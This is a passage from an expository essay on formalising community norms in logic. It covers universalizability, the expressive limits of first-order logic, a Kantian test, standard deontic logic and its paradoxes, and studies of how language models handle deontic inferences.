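where *OnlyWay*(*y*, *x*) means that $y$ has no other way to get the money from $x$. Putting Ana for $x$ and Ben for $y$ gives the conclusion Ben wanted. Putting Ben for $x$ and Carla for $y$ gives the conclusion that Carla ought to jail Ben, if she has no other way to recover her money. Ben is unlikely to accept that.

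The principle contains no names, but each duty that follows from it connects one debtor with one creditor. A universal principle can therefore create duties to particular people, as long as the language has two-place predicates.

Hare thought the argument would work even if Ben owed nothing, because Ben would have to consider what should happen if he were in Ana's position. First-order logic does not capture this step. In a model where Ben has no debts, the principle is true of him as a debtor only because its "if" part is false, so nothing follows about jailing him. The imagined debt belongs to a different model, and a first-order formula is evaluated in one model at a time. Even with this step, Hare conceded at first, a "fanatic" could accept the principle and the prison sentence. He later tried to close this gap by arguing that ideals deserve only as much weight as the preferences they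 satisfy.

Hare also distinguished universal principles from general ones, which people often confuse. A principle is *universal* if it refers to no particular individuals, and *general* to the extent that it covers a wide class of people or acts. "Always give true evidence on oath" is as universal as "Always tell the truth" but much less general. In first-order logic, a universal principle contains no constants, and adding conditions before the arrow makes it more specific. If a community writes an emergency exception into norm 2, the norm becomes less general but remains universal.

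A formula without constants keeps its truth value when two individuals trade places. Suppose Ben and Dev swapped all their properties and relations, including who had consented to what. The new model would have the same structure as the old one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005) explains that logical languages do not distinguish between models with the same structure, so any formula without constants would have the same truth value in both. This is only a weak kind of impartiality, because a designer could define a predicate *BenLike* that happens to be true only of Ben, then write a rule without constants that favours whoever is *BenLike*.

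The logician Harry Gensler tried to exclude such tricks in a system called formal ethics. It counts a property as universal only if the property is not evaluative and involves no proper names or pointer words such as "I". "Done by a Black person" is universal by this definition, though most ethical theories would treat it as irrelevant to most acts. Gensler's principle of universalizability is, roughly, that if an act is wrong, it has some universal property such that any real or hypothetical act with that property would be wrong. This principle quantifies over properties, which ordinary first-order logic does not do unless the designer includes properties among the individuals. The community can state each of its universal rules in first-order logic, but it needs a richer language to require that every moral judgment rest on such a rule.

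### Proving a rule and checking a record

In 1928, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would determine whether a first-order formula is true in all models. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. Turing showed how to write, for any computing machine, a formula that is provable if and only if the machine ever prints a 0. Since no procedure can determine for every machine whether it ever prints a 0, none can determine for every formula whether it is provable.

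A mutual-aid community is finite, but considering only finite models does not avoid the problem. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can confirm every entailment that holds in all finite models. A program can still find a counterexample to any entailment that fails in a finite model, by checking communities of one person, two people, three people and so on. When infinite models are included, a search for a proof will eventually confirm any entailment that holds, but no procedure can detect every one that fails.

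These theorems are about first-order formulas in general, and many norms are simpler. Norm 2 has only universal quantifiers, all at the front, and no functions. Suppose the community wants to know whether norm 2 entails a proposed rule of the same shape with two variables. If it does not, there is a model in which norm 2 is true and one or two people break the proposed rule. If everyone else is removed from that model, norm 2 is still true, because removing people cannot make a rule of this shape false, and the remaining people still break the proposed rule. The program therefore only has to check communities of one or two people. With the predicates *Member*, *Shares* and *Consents*, there are $2^{2+4+4} = 1{,}024$ models with two people and 8 with one, which a computer can check almost instantly.

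Norm 3 does not have this shape. It requires that a suitable time *exists*, and removing individuals from the model might remove that time.

Checking a formula against one finite record is easier still. For norm 2, a program goes through every pair of individuals, which takes 10,000 steps for 100 members, and each further variable multiplies the work by 100. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time it takes grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the input. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neil Immerman and Moshe Vardi showed that on finite models whose individuals come in a fixed order, the properties a program can check in polynomial time are exactly those expressible in first-order logic plus a mechanism for recursive definitions. Every first-order property is therefore tractable to check once the formula is fixed, but some tractable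 properties, including norm 1, have no first-order formula.

### Why first-order logic cannot compare two counts

Identity lets first-order logic count up to any number chosen in advance. "Ana made at least two requests" becomes "there are events $e$ and $f$ such that $e \neq f$ and both are requests by Ana". Larger numbers need more variables, and Westerståhl uses 19 to write out "exactly 18".

Norm 1 specifies no particular number. As with the propositional counters, a formula can require that, for each number up to some limit, if Ana's requests reach that number, her offers do too. But the formula must have a limit, and it would miss any imbalance above it.

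No cleverer formula avoids this, and the proof uses a game that *Database Theory* (Pichler, 2011) describes. Two players, Spoiler and Duplicator, start with two models and agree on the number of rounds. In each round, Spoiler picks an individual from either model and Duplicator picks one from the other. Duplicator wins if the individuals picked from one model match those picked from the other in all their properties, relations and identities.

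Duplicator can always win the game with $k$ rounds exactly when the two models agree on every formula whose quantifiers are nested at most $k$ deep. The University of Washington's *Finite Model Theory* (2025) states this theorem, due to Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Roland Fraïssé, in its lecture on the subject.

Take two records that concern Ana alone:

- In the balanced record, she made three requests and three offers.
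- In the unbalanced record, she made four requests and three offers.

Ana keeps norm 1 in the balanced record and breaks it in the unbalanced one. In a three-round game, Duplicator answers Ana with Ana, a request with a request and an offer with an offer. If Spoiler picks something new, Duplicator does too, and if Spoiler repeats an earlier pick, Duplicator repeats the item matched with it. Three rounds use at most three requests, so Duplicator can always answer and always wins. With a fourth round, Spoiler could pick all four requests in the unbalanced record, and Duplicator would have only three in the balanced record to answer with. That strategy corresponds to the formula "there are at least four requests".

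The same argument works at any depth. Any formula proposed for norm 1 has quantifiers nested to some depth $k$. If one record has $k$ requests and $k$ offers and another has $k+1$ requests and $k$ offers, Duplicator can win $k$ rounds on them. The formula therefore has the same truth value in both records, so it is wrong about one of them.

Many proofs of this sort use a shorter method, the compactness theorem. By this theorem, a set of formulas has a model if each of its finite subsets does. Pichler shows that the theorem fails when only finite models are allowed. For example, any finite set of conditions of the form "there are at least $n$ individuals" holds in some finite model, but no finite model satisfies the conditions for every $n$. The game works for finite models too, and Technion's *Computability and Definability* (2015) lists it as the way to show that no first-order formula picks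 out the finite models with an even number of individuals.

Anyone can pair off requests with offers and see what is left over, so the obstacle is in the language. Johan van Benthem compared counting tasks by how much memory a simple machine needs to do them as it reads through a list. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can check any condition on the size of a set that first-order logic can define. To find out which of two groups is larger, the machine also needs a stack, which can grow without limit.

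There are two natural repairs. One is to add a new quantifier. Westerståhl defines *more* so that it is true of two sets when the first has more elements than the second. Norm 1 then becomes "for every member $x$, there are not more requests by $x$ than offers by $x$". The other repair is to add numbers and two functions that count each member's requests and offers:

$$\forall x\,\big(\mathit{Member}(x) \rightarrow \mathit{requests}(x) \leq \mathit{offers}(x)\big)$$

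This version restores the audit that was impossible when a single atom, *balanced*, stood for the whole comparison. If Ana is a member who asked ten times and offered twice, those facts contradict the formula by ordinary arithmetic, so Ana must be breaking the norm. The audit would still miss counting errors, such as including withdrawn requests.

How hard it is to reason with arithmetic depends on which operations are allowed. Statements that use only addition and order on whole numbers are decidable, but allowing multiplication as well makes them undecidable. Norm 1 needs only a comparison. The even division of work needs more, because Osman and d'Inverno define it as a small enough difference between the actual distribution of tasks and a perfectly equal one. One measure they suggest, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, uses logarithms. A program can easily compute it for last month's record,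 but proving general theorems about it is harder.

### Kant's universal law as a change of variables

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, uses quantifiers to automate a moral test from Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on maxims they could also will to be universal laws. A maxim has the form "I will do this action for this purpose". Olson follows the reading that Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard defend, under which a maxim fails the test if the action would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone with that purpose acted the same way.

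In the main example, Karli wants money to travel and considers getting it from Jan with a promise to repay that she does not intend to keep. Olson writes her maxim as

$$\mathit{For}\big(\mathit{Does}(\mathit{karli}, \mathit{falsePromise}(\mathit{jan})),\ \mathit{HasTravelMoney}(\mathit{karli})\big)$$

To get the universal law, a program replaces the names with variables. The agent and anyone named in the purpose get universal quantifiers, and anyone named only in the action gets an existential one. Karli therefore becomes "every agent" and Jan becomes "some agent":

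$$\forall x\,\big(\mathit{Wills}(x, \mathit{HasTravelMoney}(x)) \rightarrow \exists y\,\mathit{Does}(x, \mathit{falsePromise}(y))\big)$$

In English, the universal law is that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody. In another example, Karli plans to murder Jan to be hired over Jan and keep the job. Here Jan is part of the purpose, so the universal law is about *every* rival whom an agent wants to be hired over.

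The program also needs some facts about the world. For the false promise, Olson supplies three:

1. Somebody other than Karli wants travel money.
2. A promise to repay brings in money only if the other person believes it.
3. People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

Karli must now will the universal law and her own maxim at once. Given the first fact, the universal law implies that somebody makes a false promise. By the third fact, nobody then believes promises, and so by the second, promising no longer brings in money. Karli therefore wills a world in which her false promise does not work, although in willing her maxim she also wills that it does. This contradiction makes the maxim impermissible in the logic.

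The problem with this proof is that it does not need the universal law. Karli's own plan contains a false promise, and by the third fact a single false promise destroys everyone's trust. Her plan therefore contradicts itself even if nobody else adopts it. The murder example avoids this problem. Olson assumes there that murdering a rival secures the job only if nobody murders the murderer. Karli's own crime does not put her in danger, but the universal law does, because somebody else wants to be hired over her.

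Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches, and that $\forall$ and $\exists$ cannot express this. He plans to add quantifiers for "few" and "most". If people believed promises unless *most* of them were false, Karli's lie alone would do little damage, and making it a universal law would affect the result. But "most" compares the sizes of two sets, so the Kantian test runs into the same limit as norm 1.

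Olson's system also goes beyond first-order logic by applying *Wills*, *Causes*, *For* and the operators for permissible, impermissible and obligatory to whole formulas, whereas first-order predicates apply to individuals. Olson therefore calls it a quantified modal logic. It has its own rules for these operators, including that whoever wills φ does not will ¬φ, and that if φ → ψ holds, whoever wills φ also wills ψ.

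The rule about φ → ψ is too strong. Standard modal logics restrict rules of this kind to logical truths, but Olson's proofs also apply it to ordinary facts, such as the three facts about promising. Suppose we add the fact that Karli has no travel money. Since φ → ψ is true whenever φ is false, "if Karli has travel money, then she doesn't" is true. By the rule, if Karli wills to have the money, she also wills not to have it, which contradicts the requirement of consistency. Willing a maxim commits an agent to willing its purpose, so every maxim whose purpose is still unfulfilled would fail the test once that fact was added. One such maxim is that of a surgeon who operates on a willing patient to save the patient's life, which Olson intends to be permissible. His examples avoid the problem only because they leave such facts out. A natural repair is to apply the rule only to facts that hold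 in every world the agent might imagine, such as facts about how promising works.

A further rule quantifies over formulas: for any act of willing, there is some formula ψ that must be true if the agent wills anything. Taken literally, this is trivial, because ψ can be any logical truth. The proofs use only one specific instance, that an agent who wills something is alive, and this instance needs no quantification over formulas. A third example uses it. Karli decides never to help anyone so that she has time for leisure. Everyone wants leisure, so if everyone acted on her reason, nobody would help anyone. Nobody survives without help, so Karli would not be alive to will anything. Olson concludes that Karli must help somebody. She does not owe this duty to anyone in particular, and the next section discusses whether the "somebody" belongs inside or outside the obligation.

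Undecidability also makes it harder to show that a maxim is permissible than that it is impermissible. A program can show that a maxim is impermissible by finding a contradiction, but showing that it is permissible requires establishing that no contradiction is derivable, which no procedure can do in general. Olson treats a maxim as impermissible by default if the logic cannot prove it permissible, but a program may never determine that no such proof exists.

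The test's result also depends on how the maxim describes the action. Olson notes that if Karli's maxim described the murder as destroying "a collection of cells", it might pass. Replacing names with variables removes references to particular people, but whoever writes the maxim still chooses the predicates.

### An audit of 443 real rules

Gensler's system and one of Olson's rules quantify over more than individuals. In *PolicyKG*, Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026) examined how often real norms require this, using the policies of the Asian Institute of Technology. They built a program that uses a language model to turn written policies into first-order formulas with operators for obligation, permission and prohibition, and then into constraints that a computer can check against a database. Five policy documents totalling 81 pages yielded 443 rules: 308 obligations, 75 permissions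 and 60 prohibitions.

Their audit began with an automated search of all 443 rules, and any formulas the program had produced, for six signs of higher-order logic, which quantifies over properties, sets or functions as well as individuals. The search found none. But the program had failed to produce a well-formed formula for 92 of the rules, and some of these might have needed higher-order logic. The first author therefore read all 92 and judged that first-order logic could express them. By this account, the program failed because of how the rules were written. For example, 28 were compound sentences joined by "and" or "or", 14 were very long and 10 contained bullet points.

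From zero cases in 443, Kaewsawee and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the true rate of rules that need higher-order logic. If the rate were $r$, the chance of seeing none in 443 independent rules would be $(1-r)^{443}$. This falls to 5% when

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/443} \approx 0.67\%$$

The calculation allows for the chance that the sample missed higher-order rules, but it assumes that the audit would have recognised any that were in it. The audit relied on a pattern search for most of the rules and on one person's judgment for the rest. Kaewsawee and colleagues had two outside annotators check the labels on 50 of the rules, but they report no second reader for the 92 failures. They call the result an audit finding for this collection of policies, not a proof that first-order logic is enough for institutional policies in general, and they want to repeat the audit at three or more other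 institutions.

A well-formed formula can also leave out part of its rule. One of the published examples is "All students must pay tuition fees before each semester", which becomes

$$\forall x\,\big(\mathit{Student}(x) \rightarrow O(\mathit{payFee}(x))\big)$$

The formula omits the deadline. Another formula gives students permission to live off campus but omits the condition that this applies from the second semester. All 351 formulas are well formed, but these omissions show that not all are faithful translations. They do not show that the rules need a stronger logic, because first-order logic could include both details if times were among the individuals.

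The term "first-order" is also broad here. The audit covers first-order logic with standard extensions for arithmetic and time, and its formulas contain deontic operators. Norm 1 would count as first-order by this standard, although pure first-order logic cannot express it.

Exceptions caused more trouble than higher-order constructs. In 12 cases, one rule overrides another. For example, the registrar may waive a prerequisite for documented hardship. Kaewsawee and colleagues record these overrides as labels on the constraints, for some later system to interpret, because their logic cannot let one rule defeat another. Norm 4 would need the same treatment. It is as easy to write in first-order logic as norm 2, but it still contradicts norm 2 in an emergency, as it did in propositional logic.

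## Obligation as an operator: standard deontic logic

The logics so far can state that something is forbidden, but only as a fact with no internal structure. This is why Engesser and Ciabattoni's fragment could not derive that Dev ought to return the borrowed chairs, even though Dev must return them or pay for them and is forbidden to pay.

Standard deontic logic (SDL) has an operator $O$, read "it is obligatory that", which applies to any formula, including *return* ∨ *pay*. Unlike with "not" and "or", the truth value of φ does not determine the truth value of $O\varphi$. Suppose Ben has leaked Ana's address, and today he neither tells her nor wears a hat. "Ben tells Ana" and "Ben wears a hat" are both false, but only telling her is obligatory. Ernst Mally's 1926 system failed on this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) reports that in this system, what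 ought to be and what is the case turned out to be equivalent.

### From necessity to obligation

Obligation resembles necessity, a comparison the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces back at least to tenth-century Islamic thought. In 1951, the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright based a formal system on it. As McNamara and Prakken explain in *Introduction*, a survey of the field, "possible" means "not necessary that not", so "permitted" should mean "not obligatory that not". The law that whatever is necessary is true doesn't carry over to obligation, because people don't do everything they ought to. Replacing it with the weaker law that whatever is obligatory is permitted gives the modal logic KD, which is standard deontic logic (SDL).

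SDL adds three principles to propositional logic:

- *K*: $O(\varphi \rightarrow \psi) \rightarrow (O\varphi \rightarrow O\psi)$. If a conditional is obligatory and its first part is obligatory, so is its second part.
- *D*: $O\varphi \rightarrow \neg O\neg\varphi$. If something is obligatory, its opposite is not.
- *Necessitation*: if φ is a theorem, so is $O\varphi$.

Permission and prohibition need no principles of their own, because $P\varphi$ is short for $\neg O\neg\varphi$ and $F\varphi$ for $O\neg\varphi$.

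A program can now derive Dev's duty to return the chairs. "Dev returns the chairs or pays" is equivalent to "if Dev doesn't pay, he returns the chairs", so the first duty can be written as $O(\neg\mathit{pay} \rightarrow \mathit{return})$. From this and $O\neg\mathit{pay}$, the program can use K to infer $O\,\mathit{return}$.

All three principles are open to challenge. D rules out conflicting duties, which the next section discusses. Necessitation makes every logical truth obligatory, including that Ben either tells Ana or doesn't, and von Wright rejected it. He also applied his operators to actions instead of statements, so his language could not express obligations about obligations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians keep necessitation mainly because it places SDL in a well-understood family of modal logics, and few have defended it on its merits.

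Most of the trouble comes from a principle, often called *inheritance*, that every logical consequence of a duty is also a duty. Formally, if φ entails ψ, then $O\varphi$ entails $O\psi$. This follows from K and necessitation. If φ entails ψ, then $\varphi \rightarrow \psi$ is a theorem, so $O(\varphi \rightarrow \psi)$ is a theorem by necessitation, and K gives $O\varphi \rightarrow O\psi$.

### A model in which Ben breaks norm 2

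A model of SDL contains one or more worlds, and every atom is either true or false in each world. Each world has at least one *ideal* world, where "ideal" means only that nobody there breaks the norms of the original world. $O\varphi$ is true in a world when φ is true in all of its ideal worlds, $P\varphi$ when φ is true in at least one, and $F\varphi$ when φ is true in none. The theorems of SDL are exactly the formulas that are true in every world of every such model.

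Three worlds are enough to model norm 2 as it applies to Ben and Ana. Let $s$ stand for "Ben passes on Ana's address" and $c$ for "Ana has consented".

| World | $s$ | $c$ | Its ideal worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | true | false | $w_2$ |
| $w_2$ | false | false | $w_2$ |
| $w_3$ | true | true | $w_2$ and $w_3$ |

In $w_1$, Ben shares the address without Ana's consent. The only ideal world for $w_1$ is $w_2$, where he does not share it, so $Fs$ is true in $w_1$. Since $s$ is also true in $w_1$, the model describes a violation without contradiction. In $w_3$, Ana has consented, and Ben may either share the address or keep it to himself.

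This model makes norm 2 true in the form $\neg c \rightarrow Fs$. It also makes $O(s \rightarrow c)$ true in every world, but the two formulas are not equivalent. If $w_3$ also counted as ideal for $w_1$, $O(s \rightarrow c)$ would still be true in $w_1$, but $Fs$ would be false, because Ben shares the address in $w_3$. Putting the whole conditional inside the operator therefore does not forbid Ben from sharing the address once Ana has refused. Neither formula is quite right for conditional duties, as the next section explains.

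Checking whether a formula is true in a given model is fast. Deciding whether a formula has any model is PSPACE-complete in general, but only NP-complete, as in propositional logic, if no operator occurs inside another. If a formula without nested operators has a model, it has a small one, consisting of the actual world and at most one ideal world for each operator.

### Every member, and somebody

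With quantifiers, the order of the symbols starts to matter. Suppose the community decides that every member should volunteer once a month. This could mean either of two things:

- $\forall x\,(\mathit{Member}(x) \rightarrow O\,\mathit{Volunteers}(x))$: each member ought to volunteer.
- $O\,\forall x\,(\mathit{Member}(x) \rightarrow \mathit{Volunteers}(x))$: it ought to be that every member volunteers.

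If the same people were members in every world, the formulas would be equivalent. But suppose Dev is a member who never volunteers, and in one ideal world he has left the community and still doesn't volunteer. The second formula can be true, since everyone who is a member in that world volunteers, but the first is false, because Dev is a member in the actual world and his not volunteering in that ideal world means he has no duty to volunteer. A program following the second formula could comply by expelling him.

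The first formula, by contrast, covers only current members, so it stays true even if a newcomer joins and does nothing in some ideal world. The tuition rule that Kaewsawee and colleagues translated has this form and gives each current student a duty. A community that wants to bind its current members and also exclude idle newcomers has to adopt both formulas.

The same distinction answers the question about Olson's Karli, who must help somebody. The formula $O\,\exists y\,\mathit{Helps}(\mathit{karli},y)$ is true if she helps somebody in every ideal world, even if she helps Ana in one and Ben in another. The formula $\exists y\,O\,\mathit{Helps}(\mathit{karli},y)$ is true only if she helps the same person in all of them. The first formula expresses Olson's conclusion, since Karli owes the duty to nobody in particular.

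The choice affects who is to blame. Ana needs a lift to hospital, and $O\,\exists x\,\mathit{Drives}(x,\mathit{ana})$ means that somebody ought to drive her. If nobody does, the community has failed, but it does not follow that any one member has broken a duty.

### Ross's paradox

In 1941, Alf Ross noticed an oddity that carries over to SDL in three steps:

1. It is obligatory to mail the letter: $Om$.
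2. Mailing it entails mailing it or burning it: $m \rightarrow (m \vee b)$.
3. By inheritance, it is obligatory to mail it or burn it: $O(m \vee b)$.

Someone could apparently fulfil the new obligation by burning the letter.

This causes no problem for a program that only looks for violations. Anyone who violates $O(m \vee b)$ has not mailed the letter, so they have also violated $Om$. It does cause a problem if the program counts *fulfilled* obligations, because someone who burns the letter violates $Om$ but fulfils $O(m \vee b)$, and inheritance lets us derive any number of other obligations that they also fulfil. An alignment score should therefore cover only the norms that the community stated, not those derived from them.

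Philosophers of language disagree about whether the inference is wrong or only sounds wrong. Cariani surveys the debate in *Deontic Logic and Natural Language*. Ralph Wedgwood thinks $O(m \vee b)$ is true but misleading. A speaker who knows that you should mail the letter would normally say that, so the weaker sentence suggests that burning it is also an option. Kai von Fintel links the oddity to the way people hear "or" as offering a choice. Cariani replies that people also hear "or" this way with "might" and other words unrelated to duty, yet the oddity is much weaker there. For example, "The letter must be in the drawer, so it must be in the drawer or on the desk" is a strange thing to say but hardly seems false.

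Cariani would rather give up inheritance, the rule that whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. He can't simply replace it with a requirement that every way of doing what is obligatory be permissible, because Ana ought to take good care of herself even though stealing vitamins is one way to do it. His semantics ranks broad alternatives, such as mailing a letter and burning it, instead of complete worlds, so that it can leave out details like the theft.

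*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) dismisses Ross's paradox on the ground that nobody has a reason to introduce burning. But its encoding includes a rule by which mailing the letter leads to burning it, whereas Ross's argument requires only the tautology in step 2.

Giving up inheritance would also affect Dev's case, which uses it. If SDL still lets two duties combine into one and equivalent formulas replace each other, it follows that Dev ought to *return the chairs and not pay*, which is enough to guide him. But a program could no longer derive the separate duty to return the chairs.

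### The Good Samaritan and the gentle murderer

Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan puzzle (1958) also depends on inheritance. Robbers have attacked Smith, and Jones ought to help him. If we write this as $O(h \wedge r)$, with $h$ for the help and $r$ for the robbery, then $Or$ follows, so it ought to be that somebody robbed Smith.

Norm 3 can produce the same result. Let $t$ stand for "Ben truthfully tells Ana that he passed on her address". Nobody can truthfully report a leak that never happened, so $t$ entails $s$. Now suppose that Ben has leaked the address without consent:

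1. Norm 2 gives $O\neg s$.
2. Norm 3 gives $Ot$.
3. By inheritance, $Os$.
4. By D, $\neg O\neg s$, which contradicts step 1.

Adding times to the logic would avoid the problem in Ben's case, since the leak is already in the past when he has to report it, but not in James Forrester's gentle murderer (1984). Doe ought not to kill his mother, but if he does, he ought to kill her gently. He does kill her. Killing gently entails killing, so by the same steps Doe ought to kill his mother. Adding times doesn't help here because, as McNamara and Prakken point out, the killing and its gentleness happen at the same time.

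The Good Samaritan paradox comes from a faulty translation. $O(h \wedge r)$ already requires a robbery in every ideal world, even without the inheritance rule. The sentence about Jones presupposes the robbery, so a better translation is $r \wedge Oh$, from which $Or$ does not follow.

A similar reply to the gentle murderer, inspired by Héctor-Neri Castañeda, puts only the gentleness inside the operator and leaves the killing outside. It is less convincing because it is unclear what "gently" could describe in an ideal world where Doe kills nobody. Forrester's second premise seems to be about the least bad of the worlds in which Doe kills his mother. SDL cannot single those out, but the logics described in the next section can.

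Others blame inheritance itself, and their best evidence is a case from Frank Jackson. Professor Procrastinate is the ideal person to review a book, but if he accepts the invitation he will never write the review. Jackson's verdict is that Procrastinate ought to accept and write, but that it is false that he ought to accept. Cariani notes that the verdict holds even if writing is only very unlikely, and that theories based on expected value can explain it. With invented numbers, suppose that accepting and writing is worth 10, accepting and not writing is worth −10, declining is worth 0, and the chance that he writes if he accepts is 10%. Accepting and writing beats declining, but accepting has an expected value of

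$$0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times (-10) = -8.$$

Defenders of inheritance answer that "he ought to accept and write, but he ought not to accept" sounds like a contradiction. Von Fintel argues that people reject "he ought to accept" only while ignoring the possibility that he writes. Cariani, who opposes inheritance, concedes that its critics have said little about why the combined sentence sounds so bad.

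Von Fintel also argues from grammar. English speakers say "you don't have to bring any wine" but not "you have to bring any wine". On the usual view, "any" is acceptable only where one can infer from the general to the specific, as from "you don't have to bring wine" to "you don't have to bring red wine". That inference is the contrapositive of inheritance. Cariani finds exceptions to the usual view, such as "it's fifty percent likely that Mary didn't eat any of the cookies", so this argument is not decisive either.

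Procrastinate's case is a practical problem for a program that acts in steps. The program needs something like inheritance to derive an obligation to accept from an obligation to accept and write, but accepting does damage if writing is unlikely to follow.

### Free choice permission

If the community tells Ben "you may give the address to the doctor or the nurse", he will conclude that he may give it to the doctor and that he may give it to the nurse. This conclusion does not follow in SDL. If there is only one ideal world, and in it Ben tells only the doctor, then $P(d \vee n)$ is true and $Pn$ is false.

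The obvious repair is to add the missing principle, $P(\varphi \vee \psi) \rightarrow (P\varphi \wedge P\psi)$. The result is a disaster:

1. Suppose that $P\varphi$.
2. By inheritance, $P(\varphi \vee \psi)$, for any ψ at all.
3. By the new principle, $P\psi$.

If one act is permitted, every act is, so nothing is obligatory. If φ were obligatory, then by D it would be permitted, and so not doing φ would be permitted too, which contradicts the obligation.

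Dropping inheritance does not solve the problem. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) notes that the unrestricted principle leads to a "permission explosion" even without steps that weaken a formula. For example, Norm 4 permits Ben to pass on Ana's address in an emergency. "Ben passes it on" is equivalent to "Ben passes it on and sells a copy, or passes it on and does not sell a copy". If equivalent formulas are interchangeable, the principle permits him to pass it on and sell a copy.

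Some philosophers therefore distinguish two senses of permission, while others treat the inference as something listeners add to the literal meaning. Melissa Fusco's semantics explains free choice and Ross's paradox together, but no account is generally accepted. A designer can avoid the problem by writing the permission as $Pd \wedge Pn$. To do so, the designer has to notice that the "or" in the English rule means "and", which an automatic translator could easily miss.

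### Acts beyond duty

Carla drives Ana to hospital every week for a year, although nobody could have demanded it. J. O. Urmson drew attention to such acts in 1958, and philosophers call them supererogatory, meaning beyond the call of duty. In SDL, every act is obligatory, forbidden or optional, where "optional" means that neither the act nor its omission is obligatory. Carla's driving and her choice of sock colour are both optional, so SDL represents their status with formulas of the same form.

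This is because the models divide worlds into ideal and not ideal but do not rank the ideal ones. For the same reason, SDL cannot express the advice "you can skip the meeting, but you ought to go". If we write it as $P\neg g \wedge Og$, it is a contradiction, because $P\neg g$ is short for $\neg Og$. Paul McNamara has proposed richer logics that separate "must" from "ought" and define the least one can acceptably do.

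This matters for a framework of values because many values are about doing well, not only avoiding violations. The designer could use Osman and d'Inverno's degree of satisfaction to reward Carla, but would have to define it outside SDL.

### Jørgensen's dilemma

Entailment depends on truth, but many philosophers have thought that norms, such as "Don't pass on Ana's address", are neither true nor false. If they are right, no norm can entail another. Yet the rule that nobody may pass on a member's address without consent seems to imply that Ben may not pass on Ana's, given that she is a member and hasn't consented. The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen set out this dilemma in 1937.

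The most common reply distinguishes norms from statements about norms. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an official who says "you may park here for one hour" can create a permission, while a passer-by who says the same words reports one that already exists. The report is true or false, so it can entail other reports. Some philosophers think the official's words can also be a report, made true by the permission they create.

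Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin instead developed a logic of norms themselves, based on acts such as commanding and permitting. Such a logic doesn't treat norms as true or false, so it needs new definitions of "and", "or" and "if" for connecting commands, since the usual definitions are in terms of truth.

The descriptive reading is natural for value properties, because a program can verify a report about the rules but not a command. However, this reading does not automatically support SDL. Suppose a committee adopts "answer every request for an address" on Monday and "never give out an address" on Friday. The report that both rules are in force is true, but the corresponding formulas contradict D. If the committee has never discussed a subject, it is also true that no rule covers it, whereas in SDL whatever is not forbidden is permitted. And a rulebook that requires members to mail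 letters contains no rule about mailing or burning them, but SDL derives an obligation to mail or burn them from the obligation to mail them.

SDL fits better if $O\varphi$ describes what the rules imply rather than what the rulebook contains. The ideal worlds are then those in which nobody breaks any rule, and $O\varphi$ means that φ is true in all of them. On this reading, inheritance is correct and Ross's result is harmless. It must still be possible to obey all the rules at once, because otherwise there are no ideal worlds.

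### How language models judge the same inferences

People increasingly use language models to interpret rules, so it matters whether the models' reasoning about "must" and "may" follows SDL. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 640 inferences of eleven patterns. Eight patterns relate obligation, permission and negation, such as $O\varphi \Rightarrow P\varphi$ (valid) and $P\varphi \Rightarrow O\varphi$ (invalid). The other three are Ross's inference, free choice, and the step from "you may sing" to "you may sing or dance". Some inferences agreed with common sense, some contradicted it, and some used nonsense words.

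For the last three patterns, the "correct" answer is the one the literature attributes to ordinary people, which is always the opposite of SDL's. These patterns account for 160 of the 640 items, so a program that followed SDL perfectly would score only 75%.

| Reasoner | Question only | With worked examples | Told to reason step by step | Ross items, question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2% | 97.0% | 85.3% | 40.0% |
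| GPT-4o mini | 81.4% | 87.2% | 80.5% | 50.0% |
| Phi-4 | 82.5% | 80.9% | 78.6% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.8% | 94.1% | 80.8% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 52.5% |
| Perfect SDL (calculated) | 75.0% | – | – | 0% |

GPT-4o's 97% score overstates its reasoning ability, because the worked examples gave it one item of each pattern with the answer, including Ross's original letter item. With these examples, its score on the Ross items rose from 40% to 100%.

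More surprisingly, GPT-4o accepted the step from "obligatory" to "permitted" (axiom D) in only 57% of cases when given only the question. It accepted the equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory" every time. Ozeki and colleagues trace some of the errors to wording. GPT-4o denied that "you must take care of your health" implies "you can choose to take care of your health", and many people would agree, since "can choose to" suggests that the act is optional. But this was one of five phrases for permission, so it probably does not explain all the failures.

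Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) returned to the question in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, testing newer open-weight models and scoring everyday and formal answers separately. Four of the models, trained to reason at length before answering, gave the everyday answer on only 12.5% of the Ross items and 36% of the free choice items. Three models without that training, when told to reason step by step, gave it on 50% of the Ross items and 80% of the free choice items.

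When told to use strict formal logic, the two gpt-oss models did so on at least 97% of the items where the standards differ, but when told to answer as people naturally would, they gave the everyday answer only about half the time. The everyday answers again came from the literature rather than a survey, so the results show more clearly which theory a model follows than how well it matches people. They also don't show how the strongest closed models would do.

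Models seem better at working out where a violation might be. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave nine models a classic card puzzle. Given a rule such as "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", a model must choose which of four cards could reveal a violation. The right choices are "blood" and "no gloves". OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved every problem with a rule about duties, but only 70% of those with arbitrary rules about letters and numbers. All nine models did better on the rules about duties.

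Real rulebooks are much harder. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks in which a model has to apply long legal and policy rules to a case, either directly or by translating them into a logic program. In April 2026, the best result on the hard part of one numerical test was 44.4%.

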